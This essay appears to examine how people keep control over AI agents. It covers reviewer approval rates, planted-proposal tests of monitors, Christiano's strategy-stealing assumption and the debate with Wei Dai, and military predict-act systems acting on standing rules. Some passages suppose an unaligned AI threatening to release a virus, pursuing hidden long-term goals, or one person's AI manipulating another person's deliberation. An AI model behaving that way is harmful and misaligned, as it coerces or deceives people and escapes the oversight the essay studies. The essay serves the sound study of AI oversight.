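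During the year, people individually approve 28 of about 403,000 decisions, or 0.007 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues report that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity at leading AI developers, and treat this as a warning. But the share of decisions that people approve doesn't show who is in control. The refrigerator maker's directors decide every matter that could ruin the company. People would have far less control at a company whose staff approved half of its price changes and none of its acquisitions.

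A better test, which Pistillo and colleagues also suggest, is to plant bad proposals among the real ones and count how many of the bad ones people reject. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI developers' monitoring reports.

The fifth premise is false for the refrigerator maker, which removes the delay from almost every urgent decision while its directors keep control of the large ones. The premise would be much closer to true for a company whose important decisions were urgent, irreversible and impossible to describe in advance.

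### The strategy-stealing assumption

Some AI safety researchers have asked whether people could keep their authority on a much larger scale, while competing with AI systems that nobody controls. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, and unaligned if it pursues goals of its own. An unaligned AI wouldn't have to wait for anyone's approval or find out what anyone wanted.

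In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined this contest in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Christiano builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor, who imagines dividing the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, all 100 competitors should end up with equal shares, leaving people with 99 per cent.

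The argument works only if people can match whatever the AI does. Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy for gaining about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means money, technology, security and anything else that they could use for many purposes later. People would carry out their strategy with the help of aligned AI, which could plan as well as the unaligned AI.

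The name comes from the theory of board games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark never does harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The real world is much less symmetrical, and Christiano discusses in his post many ways his assumption could fail.

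For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to release a deadly virus. People couldn't make the same threat in return, because the virus would kill them but not the AI. People also obey laws and quarrel, and many would have much weaker AI than a large company could afford. Even a small disadvantage would add up over decades, as it does between competing companies.

The assumption is therefore more useful as a goal than as a prediction. In the comments on the post, Christiano says he made it for the sake of argument, and he agrees that making it true is a separate research goal that needs a better name.

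### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Christiano later proposed separating deliberation from competition. People need time to learn about the world, settle their disagreements and work out what they want. Meanwhile, they have to earn money and defend themselves, and competition can push them to change their values or hand power to AI they don't trust. Christiano suggests that their aligned AIs could compete for them while they deliberate, since an agreement to stop competing until they had finished would be very hard to arrange.

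Suppose Alice and Bob each give an aligned AI control of their money. The AIs invest the money and protect Alice and Bob from attack while the two spend ten years deciding what kind of future they want. Alice and Bob then tell the AIs how to use the gains. Their slow deliberation doesn't delay the AIs, so it puts neither person at a disadvantage.

This works best if the AIs can gain influence without committing their owners to anything, but commitment is often profitable. If a specialised factory earns 8 per cent a year and assets that Alice could easily sell earn 6 per cent, choosing those assets leaves her with 17 per cent less money after ten years. The AI might also earn more by closing a factory that a town depends on, before Alice has decided whether she cares about the town. Some business decisions can't wait for the owners to finish thinking, and an irreversible decision would settle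 part of the question they were supposed to be considering.

### Objections and replies

Wei Dai, one of Christiano's main critics, sees a conflict between deferring to people and competing successfully. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes also has to respect the user's mistakes. An unaligned AI can plan for the long term without that constraint and may use strategies too subtle for people to understand. In the discussion below the 2019 post, Dai argues that this conflict underlies many of the failures Christiano describes.

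Christiano replies that he has broader wishes in mind than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." The user might instead tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, so the AI could choose a better business than cars. Dai objects that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspects that Christiano uses narrow wishes to argue that the AI is safe and broad ones to argue that it can compete.

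Christiano answers that the narrow examples describe methods for training the AI, and that the finished system should follow what people would prefer after reflection. This makes the plan more competitive but moves it further from human approval. A board can reject an acquisition because it doesn't understand the reasons for it. An AI that acts on what the directors would want after reflection may go ahead with it anyway, and the directors can't easily tell whether the AI has judged their wishes correctly.

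Another critic worries that a user may have no intentions about a strange enough situation. Suppose Alice's AI could protect her fortune only by helping to build a new kind of surveillance system. She has never thought about such a system, so she has no opinion for the AI to follow. If it asks her, she has to deliberate about the competition after all, and rivals can act while she thinks. Christiano answers that an AI that knows nothing about its user's aims can still follow a strategy useful for most aims. This answer is good for a choice between two ordinary investments but much weaker for the surveillance system, because Alice might object to the method however useful it was.

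Rivals could also attack the deliberation itself. If Bob's AI can persuade Alice to want what Bob wants, he doesn't need to defeat her AI. Christiano accepts that persuasion could defeat his proposal, and suggests that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately or agree not to manipulate each other. But people who stop listening to outsiders can't learn from them, and Alice would need some way to tell manipulation from honest argument.

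Dai adds that competition may keep deliberation sound. A company with foolish beliefs loses money, but an owner whose AI earns the money can hold the same beliefs indefinitely. Dai thought people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 per cent from easily avoidable failures and another 10 per cent from ones that are harder to avoid. Neither estimate is based on data, but Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check and that removing it would be risky.

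He also doubted that people would have enough time. He had imagined a period of at least ten years, perhaps as long as a generation, but acknowledged that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess was that some people would take years or decades to decide, after quick agreements had protected them from losing too much by being slow. If those agreements held, he thought each year of waiting would lose very little, perhaps a billionth of the distant future's value, so a 30-year delay would lose 0.000003 per cent. But people would have to make the agreements quickly, before they had worked out what they wanted, and the side that expected to win might refuse to sign.

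### When a standing rule is no longer approval

An instruction to gain influence and keep the user in control is an extremely broad standing rule. Armies use narrower rules that raise the same problem. Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that AI is reducing Boyd's four-step loop to two steps, "predict-act". The software predicts what an enemy will do and calculates a confidence score for the prediction. If the score exceeds a threshold that a commander set beforehand, the machine acts without waiting for human approval.

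White says some defences already work this way. The US Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome predict where an incoming missile will be and fire automatically. A person decides in advance when the machine may fire.

The right confidence level depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If *C* is the harm from acting when there is no threat, and *B* is the harm that acting prevents when the threat is real, the machine should act when the probability of a real threat exceeds

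*C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose a missile would do $500 million of damage to a ship, and an interceptor fired at nothing wastes $1 million. The ship should fire if the chance of a real missile is above about 0.2 per cent. If the object might be an airliner, firing by mistake would do far more harm, so the required probability is far higher. For a pre-emptive attack on a nuclear power, suppose that starting a war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as waiting when a real attack is coming. The probability of a real attack would then have to be above about 99 per cent to justify striking first.

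Predictions of rare events seldom deserve that much confidence. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If an enemy prepares to attack on one day in 10,000, only about 9 per cent of the alarms will be real. The software might report a much higher figure, and there have been too few attacks for anyone to check it properly.

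White warns that a sensor fault could make one country's system attack and another country's system respond before any leader knew there was a crisis. He compares this to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped roughly a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes. He would require near-certainty before a machine acted in an ambiguous crisis, accept less certainty in a fast defensive battle, and make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty. Commanders would also have their staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind randomly chosen AI plans, so that they kept the ability to judge them.

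These precautions would reduce the danger, but they don't make every predict-act system human-approved. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic guns for an hour, in waters without civilian traffic, has approved their shots in a useful sense, because the captain knows what they will shoot at and roughly what will happen if they do. A president who tells a machine to attack whenever it calculates at least a 99 per cent chance that an enemy is about to strike has delegated the decision to start a war, without knowing when the machine will attack, what it will hit or what evidence it will use.

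The approval given by a standing rule also weakens when circumstances change. One reader, replying to White, points out that a confidence score reflects training data and choices made months or years before the fight. A rule that a government approved in peacetime could still be in force during a crisis that its drafters never imagined. A time limit would help. If the captain's permission ends after an hour, the guns can still fire within seconds, but someone has to reassess the situation before they may continue.
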